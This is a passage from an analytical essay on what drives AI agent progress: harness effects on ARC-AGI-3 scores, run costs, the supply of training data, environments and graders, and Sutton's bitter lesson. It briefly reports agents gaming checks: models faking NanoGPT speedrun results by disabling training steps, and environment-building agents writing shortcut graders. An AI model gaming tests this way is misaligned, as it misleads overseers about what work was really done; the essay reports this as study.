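Without a checker, somebody still has to choose which of the ten attempts to use, and a random choice is right 20% of the time, the same as a single try. A flawed checker improves on that, but only up to a limit. Suppose it accepts every correct solution and a tenth of the wrong ones. Of every 100 attempts, it accepts 20 correct ones and 8 wrong ones, so an accepted attempt is right 71% of the time, and more attempts cannot raise that. If it accepts a quarter of the wrong ones, the limit is 50%.

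Voting works for some questions with short answers. If the right answer turns up in 20% of attempts and the wrong answers are all different, the right answer wins. But if one wrong answer turns up in 30% of attempts, that answer wins instead, and more reliably as the number of attempts grows.

### Two scores for one model

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the ARC Prize Foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the foundation published on 3 September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and the score depends on how few actions it takes compared with people.

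The Standard harness and the Provider Adapter differ mainly in what the model remembers. The Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next, and it replaces the record with a shorter version when it gets long, which is called compaction.

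OpenAI had found in July how much these two features matter. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, playing with the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol therefore had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and a few brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens.

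Astra's full results are consistent with this. With the Standard harness, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning turned off. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. On games Astra solved both ways, the adapter runs used about half as many tokens.

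Astra's 62.7% is the score to compare with other models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people, including its own journalists, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The rise from 7.8% to 62.7% reflects a better model, because both models used the same kind of harness. The 99.9% shows what Astra can do with the memory features that OpenAI built for it, which any paying developer can use. ARC Prize adds that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and that neither score establishes general intelligence.

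A harness can raise a weaker model's score just as much. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% with the Standard harness, and TNW reports that it cleared every level with an Nvidia harness. Strands Agents, which develops an open-source harness, claims 99.95% for the same model. So on this benchmark, better software added about 70 points to Opus 5's score without further training.

### Tools and verification

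Results like these seem to support Marcus's suspicion that much recent progress came from tools and harnesses rather than from scaling up the models. He sees this as support for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with software that follows explicit rules. In his view, the METR chart does not prove that another trillion dollars of scaling would keep the trend going.

He has a point about scale, at least in pretraining, because o3 is much better than GPT-4 but used less than three times the training compute. The flat results on HealthBench also fit his view that these techniques work best where software can check the answer.

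But tools and harnesses can't account for most of the growth. AISI used a simple harness and capped every model at 2.5 million tokens in its standard hacking tests, but horizons still doubled about every 4.7 months from late 2024. Tools alone did little for older models. GPT-4 could run commands in METR's tests, but in many of its failed runs it kept repeating a command that didn't work.

Astra's results make it hard to separate the model from its tools. ARC Prize also tested Astra with an experimental harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote programs to find routes, handle combat, deal with moving patrols, and check its predictions against what happened. These were symbolic tools of the kind Marcus has in mind, but the model chose which ones to build. Marcus is probably right that models would score far lower without such tools, but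 models becoming more skilled with tools is still progress in the models.

### The cost of a run

Longer runs cost more, which could slow the trend in practice even if scores keep rising. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord proposes measuring an agent's hourly cost as the cost of running the model on a task at the model's 50% horizon, divided by the hours the task takes a person.

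Ord read the hourly costs of several models from METR's chart of horizon against spending. At their most economical task lengths, the models cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (o3), compared with about $120 an hour for a human software engineer. But the hourly cost rose steeply as a model approached its limit. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much (roughly $240 compared with $10). At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour.

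These prices also cover many failed runs. An agent that costs $240 a run and succeeds half the time costs $480 per success, while an engineer would do the same work for $240.

Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord calls this moderate evidence that the METR trend depends partly on spending that can't keep growing, in which case real use would fall increasingly behind the trend. He cautions that the chart covered few models and that METR's prices for OpenAI's models were only estimates, which may be several times too high.

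Epoch AI replied that Ord looked only at the best models of their day, and that any given ability soon gets cheaper. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a given ability generally falls five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, an agent that costs three times as much as a person would cost the same in six to eight months.

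The fall may slow, because very small models might never make good agents, and benchmarks tend to overstate the ability of small models trained to imitate large ones. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark score has dropped remarkably fast, but also that much recent progress was possible only with more expensive models. It estimates the gain from better algorithms at about threefold a year, after removing the effect of cheaper chips and using open models to remove the effect of competition.

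Epoch AI warns that if current trends continue, a shortage of computing power is probably near, especially for agents' long-running work, and that it would raise the price of the best models. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to late 2026. On METR's current trend, horizons grow tenfold each year. If token use rises in proportion to task length, capacity is growing too slowly for developers to run as many horizon-length tasks next year as this year, unless models use tokens more efficiently.

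So Ord is probably right about the newest and longest tasks, and Epoch AI about everything a year or so behind them. But a falling price doesn't help much if spending more stops producing results. The NanoGPT speedrun is a test of this. METR (2026) used it to measure the expenditure horizons of six models (the budgets above which people are better value), which ranged from $0 to $3,300. People produce each 1% of speedup for $2,500, so the $10,000 that each agent could spend would have bought 4% from people, while the best agent achieved about 1.5%.

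Costs rose for people too. The Decoder reports that human work on the speedrun had cost an estimated $250,000 for a 33-fold speedup. That is about $700 for each 1% speedup, so the price had more than tripled by the time the agents started. The project's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, but most were adjustments to existing settings. The models also tried several times to fake a faster result, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the end.

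METR tested the agents working alone, whereas researchers normally use them as assistants. It expects that people who chose well when to use an agent would do better than either agents or people working alone, but some of its earlier studies found that people with AI did worse than people without it. The test also predates Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra.

### Bought or learned

An improvement is bought if an older model could match it with the same money and harness, and learned otherwise. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains that rising costs alone don't show whether an improvement was bought or learned. An agent may cost more because it spends more on the same task, or because it now completes larger tasks, which take more work anyway. Redwood thinks most recent progress probably did not come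 from unsustainable growth in run-time spending.

The AISI results suggest that better models drove most of the gains on hacking exercises. With tokens held at 2.5 million, time horizons grew about 60% as fast as they did with 50 million. The other 40% needed the larger budget, but the trend lines suggest that year-old models could hardly use it, so extra tokens alone would not have given them the same gains. On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, new software raised Opus 5's score from 30% to nearly 100% without further training.

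However, TNW puts Astra's price per token at two and a half times Sol's, so a test that gives both the same number of tokens allows more spending on Astra. A better comparison would run several generations of models on METR's tasks in the same harnesses, with limits of $1, $10, $100 and $1,000 per attempt. If the gains come mostly from higher spending, old and new models would have similar horizons at each limit, and the newest would lead only when evaluators spent more on it. If the gains come mostly from training, the newer models would lead at every limit. If the best horizon at $100 per attempt doubled only once a year while the unrestricted one kept doubling every 3.6 months, about 70% of the growth on METR's chart would depend on rising spending.

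## Whether data and training environments will run short

More computation is useful only if a developer has enough to train on. Pretraining needs text, while reinforcement learning needs tasks, environments to attempt them in, and graders that can tell good work from bad. Graders now look more likely than text to hold agents back, though researchers have worried longest about text.

### The stock of text

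Villalobos, Ho and colleagues made the best-known forecast in *Will we run out of data?* (2022) and later updated it with figures for 2024. They estimated that the web pages search engines can find held about 510 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Only 10–40% of that text is good enough to train on, but training on good text several times is useful. These two adjustments roughly cancel, leaving the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens.

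The largest known training sets in 2024 had 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a set of 15 trillion tokens would grow to 400 trillion in just under four years. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use up the available text between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. That date would come about a year earlier if developers trained smaller models on extra text to make them cheap to run.

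Leading models have probably needed less text than this forecast assumed. The forecast relies on a rule that the ideal amount of text grows with the square root of training compute. Most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, so they needed at most 1.7 times as much text. The old trend would have required almost nine times as much text. This only postponed the shortage, since Epoch AI expected pretraining to grow again.

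Developers can also train on text that models write. In 2024 the evidence was mixed. Models that trained repeatedly on their own output became more uniform and less realistic, but the method worked well in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check the output. Agent developers have built on that success. In *SWE-Universe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a large model attempt software tasks and kept 500,000 successful attempts, about 30 billion tokens. Further training on these raised a smaller model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 50% to over 61%. Thirty billion tokens is only 0.2% of a 15-trillion-token training set, so a relatively small amount of well-chosen text can improve a model substantially.

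Private text is another source, but Villalobos and colleagues calculated that social media and messages would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, and using them would seriously breach privacy. The private data that developers now buy is more specialised. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* describes data sellers spending heavily on companies' private code. According to 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the data trade, one record of a person using an app can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $450), and a complete recording of a piece of work for about 10,000 yuan.

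### A repository, a bug and hidden tests

Suppose an open-source calendar program crashed on 29 February until a volunteer fixed it. To turn this into an RL environment, a builder takes the code as it was just before the fix and installs it in a container, a sealed package that includes the operating system and every library the program needs. A user's bug report becomes the agent's instruction.

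The volunteer also wrote two tests, which fail on the broken code and pass on the repaired code. The builder hides these from the agent. When the agent submits its repair, the grader copies in the hidden tests, runs them along with the project's older tests, and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass.

Several things can go wrong. If the builder leaves the project's later history in the container, the agent can look up the volunteer's fix. Old libraries may no longer install. A correct fix may also fail a hidden test that checks for something the bug report never mentioned, such as the exact wording of an error message.

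Environments for office work are usually copies of websites or programs. In a copy of Excel, for example, the agent might have to build a table of revenue by region, which the grader compares with a reference answer. One copy can support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often supports only one.

### What environments cost

Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, gathered prices from 18 people at AI developers and environment companies. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, and a few complex software tasks cost $20,000. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that a copy of a website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. A faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Buyers pay four or five times as much for exclusive use.

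Specialist start-ups and developers' own teams build many of these environments, as do older data-labelling companies such as Mercor and Surge, which can quickly find large numbers of experts. Software companies sometimes help build environments around their own products.

Spending on environments has grown quickly. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026, so large developers can afford many more environments.

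Figures for the wider market are harder to interpret because they cover more than training environments. Mercor's revenue reached $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% on a year earlier, and 91% of it came from AI model developers, according to a report by The Information relayed by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂*. But Mercor also sells expert marking and model evaluation, and it bought the environment builder Deeptune only in July, as Riley (2026) reported in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* points out that the $500 million a year Chinese developers reportedly spend with American data companies also covers more than environments.

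Companies that sell training tasks have an interest in persuading developers to buy expensive ones. One seller, Mechanize, argues in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that each task uses about $2,400 of computation. It assumes that a developer uses each task five times, with 64 attempts per use and 500,000 tokens per attempt. At $15 per million tokens, each use costs $480. The $15 looks like a price for customers, and a developer running its own model may pay much less. At $3 per million, all five uses would cost $480. Even so, a faulty task can easily waste more money in computation than it cost to buy.

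Barber and Denain's interviewees said that finding experts was fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work was hard. Some contractors may have a language model write the tasks. 硅星人Pro reports that developers who buy data now measure what each batch adds and have blacklisted suppliers over messy data.

### Tasks that models build

Automatic generation could make tasks far cheaper to produce. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) put new bugs into working Python code and kept those that made existing tests fail. Chen and colleagues had an agent turn past GitHub fixes into environments like the calendar example. *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) deleted working features from programs, asked agents to rebuild them, and used the original code's behaviour to write the tests. *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues,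 2026) had a model invent 64 whole apps, with databases and tasks.

| Work | Tasks | Training method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 50,137 | Imitation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7% to 40% on SWE-bench Verified |
| Chen and colleagues | 807,693 | RL | about 32% to 42% on SWE-bench Multilingual |
| Ye and colleagues | 5,545 | RL | 10% to 22% on DeepSWE, 64% to 72% on Terminal-Bench |
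| Szot and colleagues | 458,752 | Imitation of GLM-5.2 | 30 points better on average than training on an earlier public dataset |

The two imitation results show that generated tasks can help a weaker model catch up with a stronger one. The RL results are better evidence that a model can improve without copying a teacher.

Yang and colleagues spent $1,360, or less than 3 cents a task, and about 20 hours of one person's time. They kept costs low by putting hundreds of bugs into each working environment. Building a separate environment for each task costs more. According to *Change2Task* (2026), daVinci-Env spent about $891,000 on 45,320 environments, or about $20 each. That is a tenth of the lowest price that Barber and Denain heard.

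Tasks that are cheap to produce tend to be small. The typical bug in SWE-smith changes five lines of code. The typical solution in CodeMidas changes 142 lines, which is probably still far less work than the 200-hour tasks in METR's latest suite.

Quality is a bigger problem. Chen and colleagues found that the agents building environments also cheated. In a test on 320 past fixes, Claude Opus 4.5 built a grader that could tell the broken code from the repaired code 85% of the time. But in about one in twelve of these cases, the grader took a shortcut, such as searching the source code for the expected change instead of running the program. A second model caught such graders, but some finished environments still had vague instructions or tests that didn't match the instructions. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns that an environment can pass simple checks without ever running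 the intended tests.

Ye and colleagues filtered training tasks by running each one in six fresh containers, having agents search for leaked answers, and having another model compare the test results with its own review of the solutions. They also dropped tasks that a strong model always or never solved. Training on 3,000 of the remaining tasks gave better results than training on 8,000 unfiltered ones in all three evaluations. Training on 1,000 filtered tasks was slightly better in two of them.

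More good tasks still raised scores on DeepSWE, but the first 1,000 produced about two thirds of the full dataset's gain and the other 4,500 produced the rest. Szot and colleagues trained 849 models on different data mixtures and found that variety matters more as datasets grow, with new tools and databases eventually helping more than further tasks that use the same tools. Counting tasks alone therefore overstates the supply of useful training data.

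The supply of past fixes on GitHub is also finite. Chen and colleagues filtered 33.3 million proposed code changes from five years down to about a million, favouring those with tests and a linked problem report. They have already turned most of these into environments. Deleting features from existing code provides a larger supply, but installing unfamiliar software is still difficult. *EnvAgent* (2026) reports that Codex and Claude Code built working environments for an average of 23.5 out of 54 projects, while a specialised system did so for 43.5.

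### Why good graders are scarce

In all these coding projects, running the program settles whether an answer is right. Longer and more open-ended work often has no such test.

If a task takes a person a week and an expert paid $100 an hour needs four hours to check each attempt, marking 64 attempts costs $25,600. That is many times the usual price of a task, and the developer has to pay it again whenever it reuses the task. Automatic checks can also be slow. For example, grading an attempt to improve a method for training models may require training a model.

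Harder tasks also need more accurate graders, because a grader that works well on easy tasks can be useless on the hardest ones in the training set. Suppose a grader wrongly accepts 2% of failed attempts. If the agent succeeds half the time, about 2% of the rewards go to failed attempts, but if it succeeds only 2% of the time, about half do. Developers do train on tasks this hard. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees put the minimum success rate for a useful task at around 2–3%.

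Even carefully chosen tests have faults. According to 硅星人Pro, OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks and found serious problems in 59.4% of them. It chose to audit tasks that models often failed, so the share across the whole benchmark is probably much lower.

For some work, experts don't agree on what a good answer looks like. Two engineers may prefer different fixes that both pass the tests, and two consultants may disagree about whether a slide deck is convincing.

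### Rubrics, judges and self-play

Developers often grade such work with a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. According to ChinaTalk, a seller may build a copy of PowerPoint and hire consultants and designers to write a rubric for slide decks. A language model can then apply the rubric to thousands of attempts, so the developer pays for the experts' judgement only once. Doctors do similar work for medical answers. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) describes a former Stanford teacher of emergency medicine who draws on cases from her own career.

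Rubrics can miss important flaws in an agent's work. *GLM-5* (2026) describes training on slides with automatic checks of their rendering and layout. These checks can catch text that runs off the page, but a deck can pass them and still make a bad argument.

*Skill2Env* (2026) offers some evidence that rubrics help. It reports gains on many agent benchmarks after a model imitated 1,500 high-scoring attempts in environments with rubric-based graders. But that training used the scores only to choose which attempts the model would imitate. RL is a much harder test of a rubric, because the model keeps adjusting to whatever the grader rewards.

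Model judges also make mistakes. The judge that Chen and colleagues used to assess the quality of tasks matched human labels about 79% of the time. That is accurate enough for discarding bad tasks when tasks are plentiful, but a judge of attempts with the same accuracy would give many false rewards. Combining model judges with tests helps. *R2E-Gym* (2025) reports that tests and a model that judges code without running it have different strengths, and that using both to choose among attempts raised its agent's score to 51% on SWE-bench Verified.

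Self-play takes a different approach by letting the model set its own problems. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, trained one model in two roles. In the first, it broke a working program and wrote a test script that exposed the bug. In the second, it tried to repair the program. If a share s of the repair attempts succeeded, the reward for setting the bug was:

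reward = 1 − 1.8s, for s between 0 and 1

A bug that the model fixed in one of eight attempts earned 0.78, and one it fixed in seven of eight earned −0.58. Bugs that it always or never fixed earned −0.8, and invalid ones earned −1.

The model's score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on SWE-bench Pro. It stayed ahead of a model trained on the same programs with human-written problem descriptions and tests. The model also did better when it kept inventing new bugs during training than when it trained on a fixed collection of bugs from earlier runs.

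When Wei and colleagues simply asked for bugs, though, the model made trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. It did better when they told it to remove large pieces of code or undo past improvements. Rewarding it for bugs of the right difficulty made almost no difference, perhaps because a success rate from a few attempts gives little information about why a bug was hard. *SWE-growth* (2026) proposes having a fixed teacher model attempt the same bugs, which could help separate hard problems from impossible ones.

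Self-play still needed real programs whose behaviour a test could check. It greatly increased the number of coding tasks but didn't provide a way to grade a business plan or a research proposal.

### Which supply will run out first

The case for a shortage is strongest for open-ended work. Developers were still buying more expert work from Mercor in 2026, well after researchers had learned to generate coding tasks for a few cents. Part of the growth may reflect larger training budgets, but developers evidently still want something from experts that automatic methods don't provide.

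However, better models are also better at building training environments. SWE-smith still needed a person to check how to install each project, but agents now do this work for hundreds of thousands of environments. When METR investigated Anthropic, it also saw no significant limit on data over the next 12 months.

A shortage of coding tasks is unlikely to stop progress soon, because models can break, delete or extend working software and use the original to check the answer. This method requires a working original, so it is much less useful for research or management, where nobody has the right answer in advance. Developers will probably run short of trustworthy graders for those fields well before they run short of text or coding environments.

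A developer could test whether models can supply their own training tasks and graders by training a model over several rounds on open-ended tasks that earlier models wrote and graded. After each round, experts would grade a sample of the model's work without knowing which round it came from. If the experts' grades kept rising along with the model grader's, models could supply both. If only the model grader's grades rose, generating more tasks would not help, and progress would depend on how much expert judgement the developer could buy.

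## What the bitter lesson implies for language-model agents

A developer that has to buy expert judgement depends on people in a way that Richard Sutton has warned against for years. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. Many people who build language models think the essay supports their approach, but Sutton expects something else to overtake language models for the reasons the essay gives.

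### Four fields where computation won

In chess, most researchers tried to program in human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching huge numbers of positions. Go programs succeeded about 20 years later by combining search with learning to judge positions by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical systems that did far more computation beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers first wrote programs to look for edges and simple shapes, then abandoned them for neural networks that learn what to look for.

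Each time, Sutton argues, building in human knowledge helps at first and pleases the researcher, but then progress levels off and a method that scales with computation eventually overtakes the approach. Researchers keep making this mistake because they plan as if computing power were fixed. Its cost keeps falling, and far more becomes available within slightly more than the length of a typical project. Sutton writes that search and learning are the two kinds of method that seem able to use any amount of computing power.

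Sutton accepts that human knowledge helps in the short term and need not conflict with using more computation, though in practice researchers who spend time on one have less time for the other. He also thinks that researchers will still need new ideas as computers get bigger. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says that they need sophisticated algorithms that scale with computation.

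### Why both sides cite it

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, writes in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) that Sutton's essay has become "a bit of biblical text" among people who build language models. He says they routinely ask whether an idea is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it will benefit automatically from added computation. They assume that language models qualify because the models improve so regularly with computation. The field's history also supports their assumption, since language processing long relied on hand-written rules and Sutton himself calls the success of neural networks at language an amazing breakthrough.

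Reinforcement learning strengthens the case, because the agent learns by trial and error instead of imitation. In the file-conversion task, nobody shows the agent which commands to run. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of gains came from later training alone. If so, those gains didn't require more human text, although people still chose the tasks and designed the rewards.

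An even clearer example is AlphaProof, a system described in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) that won a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated and learned from 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Sutton count AlphaProof and DeepSeek's reasoning model as signs that AI may already be moving beyond human data.

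Sutton was harsher five months later, in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*. He called it an open question whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson, because they use massive computation but also build in a great deal of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them, in which case the lesson would apply to language models as it did to the old chess programs.

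### What learning from experience would involve

Silver and Sutton want an agent to have one stream of experience that lasts for months or years, instead of a series of separate tasks. It would act through instruments and machines as well as text, learn to predict the effects of its actions, and use those predictions to plan.

The agent Silver and Sutton describe would learn from measured consequences, which they call grounded rewards. An expert who scores a cake recipe by reading it is only guessing how the cake will taste, so an agent trained on those scores can't find a recipe better than the expert is able to recognise. People who eat the cake can give a better signal. Silver and Sutton make a similar point about reasoning: an agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and only contact with the world could have corrected it.

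Sutton would also change how agents learn from long tasks. In the form of RL described earlier, a failed attempt with 199 sensible commands and one disastrous one makes all 200 less likely. Sutton's method, temporal-difference learning, uses a value function, which estimates at every step how well things are going. In its simplest form, each action earns:

signal = reward + value after the action − value before it

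Suppose the agent has a 60% chance of success before it deletes a file it needs, and a 5% chance afterwards. That command gets a signal of −0.55, while sensible commands that left the chance unchanged get zero. Learning to estimate those chances is difficult. In the interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Patel mentions doubts in a DeepSeek paper that a model can learn to judge unfinished attempts, because they can go in so many directions. Sutskever expects value functions, which make these estimates, to work and to make RL more efficient, but he thinks slower training without them could achieve the same things.

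### Goals, and learning on the job

Sutton's most sweeping objection is that language models have no goals. Predicting the next word doesn't change the world, he says, and nothing in a conversation defines the right thing to say. This describes pretraining well, but an agent trained with RL acts, sees the result and gets a reward if it succeeds. When Patel brought up models that had won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton answered that mathematics is like planning with known rules, whereas an agent has to learn how the physical world behaves. Software falls between the two. An agent can't deduce everything an unfamiliar program will do, but it can run the program and find out, so the objection is weak against coding agents.

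Sutton's complaint that models stop learning once people start using them is much stronger. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel connects it to the bitter lesson by arguing that most of the computation spent on a language model goes into running it, and the model learns nothing from this. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed add the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent, partly because it contains so many other agents. On this view, no amount of advance training can cover the client, codebase or colleagues that a particular agent will meet.

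They reject synthetic data for the same reason. Javed asks who would generate it if all the engineers at the big labs went on holiday. Self-play on software only partly answers this objection, because it starts from programs that people wrote.

### Paying for one skill at a time

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, finds evidence of the same weakness in developers' spending on environments that teach models to use a browser or make a financial model in Excel. People don't need to rehearse every program they might use. Patel reasons that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that human-level AI is not close if they won't.

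One reply is that teaching a common skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model relearn it for each customer. Patel accepts this for browsers and terminals, but argues that most jobs depend on local knowledge. He recalls a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told them a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel argues that nobody would think it worthwhile to build a training pipeline for one lab's slides, and then another for the lab's next small task.

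Others reply that developers only need to automate AI research, and the automated researchers can then work out how to make models learn better. Patel finds it implausible that a system that can't learn as well as a child would solve that problem. He also asks why a developer with this plan would teach its models to make PowerPoint slides. The answer is that selling office skills pays for the research. Spending on environments is therefore good evidence of what today's models can't learn on their own, but not of what developers expect in two years.

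Sutskever suspects that the environments also distort the scores. Developers want good results on release day, so they take inspiration from the benchmarks when deciding what to train on. If models also generalise badly, that would explain why they do well on tests but make strange mistakes at work. His example is a coding model that fixes one bug by introducing a second, then fixes the second by bringing back the first.

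The evidence on transfer to untrained tasks is mixed. Training a model to rebuild deleted features also raised its score on Terminal-Bench, and training on pairs of linked maths problems improved results on longer chains. But RL on a single geometry skill helped much less on problems that combined skills, and Epoch AI found no acceleration in WeirdML scores. GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 are harder to attribute to practice on similar tasks, although developers can practise on the public games.

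The successes would not persuade Sutton. He says that nothing in gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights, makes a model generalise well, and that researchers tinker until it does. He also points out that nobody knows exactly what data these models were trained on, so strong claims about their generalisation, including his own, are difficult to prove. The results are consistent with a model that transfers skills to similar tasks and does worse on less similar ones, but they don't measure how far it falls short of a person.

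### Pretraining as a starting point

The best reply to Sutton is that imitation makes learning from experience possible. RL can only reinforce successes, and an untrained model almost never succeeds. If it chose each token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, it would produce a particular ten-token command once in 10⁵⁰ attempts on average. Pretraining on human text raises that chance enough for RL to begin.

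Patel borrows Sutskever's comparison of pretraining data to fossil fuels, which will run out but were a necessary step between water wheels and solar panels. He also notes that AlphaGo became superhuman at Go after first learning from human games, though AlphaZero, which learned without them, was better still. Training on human data may therefore limit how good a system can get without preventing it from becoming superhuman.

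Sutton answers that in every case of the bitter lesson, people could have started with human knowledge and then scaled up, but in practice they became attached to the knowledge and lost. Developers who now spend heavily on RL seem to have heeded at least part of this warning about researchers' habits. By 2026 the disagreement had narrowed. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Javed says that developers can do as much pretraining as they like, and that his big disagreement is over what happens afterwards, when the model stops learning.

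Karpathy defends pretraining by comparing it with evolution. TBPN Digest's *Andrej Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly 'bitter lesson' compliant* (2025) reports that he agrees with Sutton about how much humans influence language models, from the choice of data to the design of rewards. But he denies that animals learn from nothing, because evolution has already shaped their brains. A zebra, for example, can run within minutes of birth. Developers can't repeat evolution, so they pretrain models on internet data instead. In an interview that Willison quotes, Karpathy calls these models "ghosts or spirits" because they come from imitating people.

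According to Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Patel disputes the comparison. Evolution has to fit everything into about three gigabytes of DNA, so it passes on a way of learning more than a store of knowledge. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each takes up 2,000 gigabytes. Karpathy accepts that DNA contains learning algorithms, but says that developers want something useful and don't need it to be an animal. This is a reasonable defence of today's agents, though it implies that they lack an ability evolution gave to animals.

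### What the lesson means for harnesses

Harnesses often contain human knowledge about a task, so the bitter lesson predicts that better models will make much of that knowledge unnecessary. OpenAI described such a case in a 2025 paper on competitive programming. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, its engineers built a system around o1 that generated many programs, grouped similar ones and chose which to submit with a strategy designed for the contest. The system placed in the 49th percentile. o3 later reached the gold-medal standard on the same problems without the hand-made strategy. During training, it had learned on its own to write a slow, simple program and use it to check a faster one.

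Specialised software still helps on some other tasks. A purpose-built system got nearly twice as many unfamiliar software projects running as the general coding agents Codex and Claude Code. Even Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that preserved its reasoning between moves.

These two harnesses should differ in how long they stay useful. Instructions for installing software contain knowledge that a better model could learn for itself, as o3 did with its checking method. Memory contains no knowledge of any particular game, and a better model may make better use of it. We can't predict from the bitter lesson when a harness will stop helping, but a harness takes little work to write, so one that helps for only six months can still be worth having.

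### How far past winners predict the next one

Sutton generalises from a few successes, all in fields where a program can count wins or errors. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks which other problems are similar enough for search and learning to work. Sutton told Patel that the lesson is an observation about 70 years of history and need not hold for the next 70.

The recent shift from reinforcement learning (RL) in simulators to language models fits the bitter lesson poorly. RL systems mastered Go, StarCraft and other games, but as Silver and Sutton acknowledge, they never extended to open-ended problems with unclear rewards. Researchers largely dropped them for models trained on human text, so the approach with more human knowledge won, at least for several years. Sutton can reply that such knowledge always helps in the short term, but he sets no limit on how long that lasts, so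 the lesson is of little use for predicting the next two years of benchmark scores.

The argument also depends on computation continuing to get cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows tenfold about every 17 months, mostly because developers spend more. With a fixed budget, the same increase would take nearly six years. The lesson might still hold in the long run, but agents' scores would probably rise much more slowly.

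An agent that learns from the real world can learn only as fast as it sees the results of its actions. A program can play millions of games of Go in a day, but an agent that gives health advice has to wait months to see whether the advice worked. Silver and Sutton note that drug trials can't finish overnight and suggest that such delays may slow AI's self-improvement. Simulators would avoid the wait, but Sutton considers any simulator that people build far too small to represent the real world. Javed proposes that agents learn their own simulators from experience and keep correcting them. Until that works, learning from experience scales with computation mainly where experience takes little time and money to produce, as in software and mathematics, where language-model agents already learn by trial and error.

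The bitter lesson favours general methods that scale with computation over hand-written rules, but it doesn't determine which general method will win. Pretraining followed by RL is one such method, and an agent that learns everything from its own experience is another.

### Continual learning in 2026

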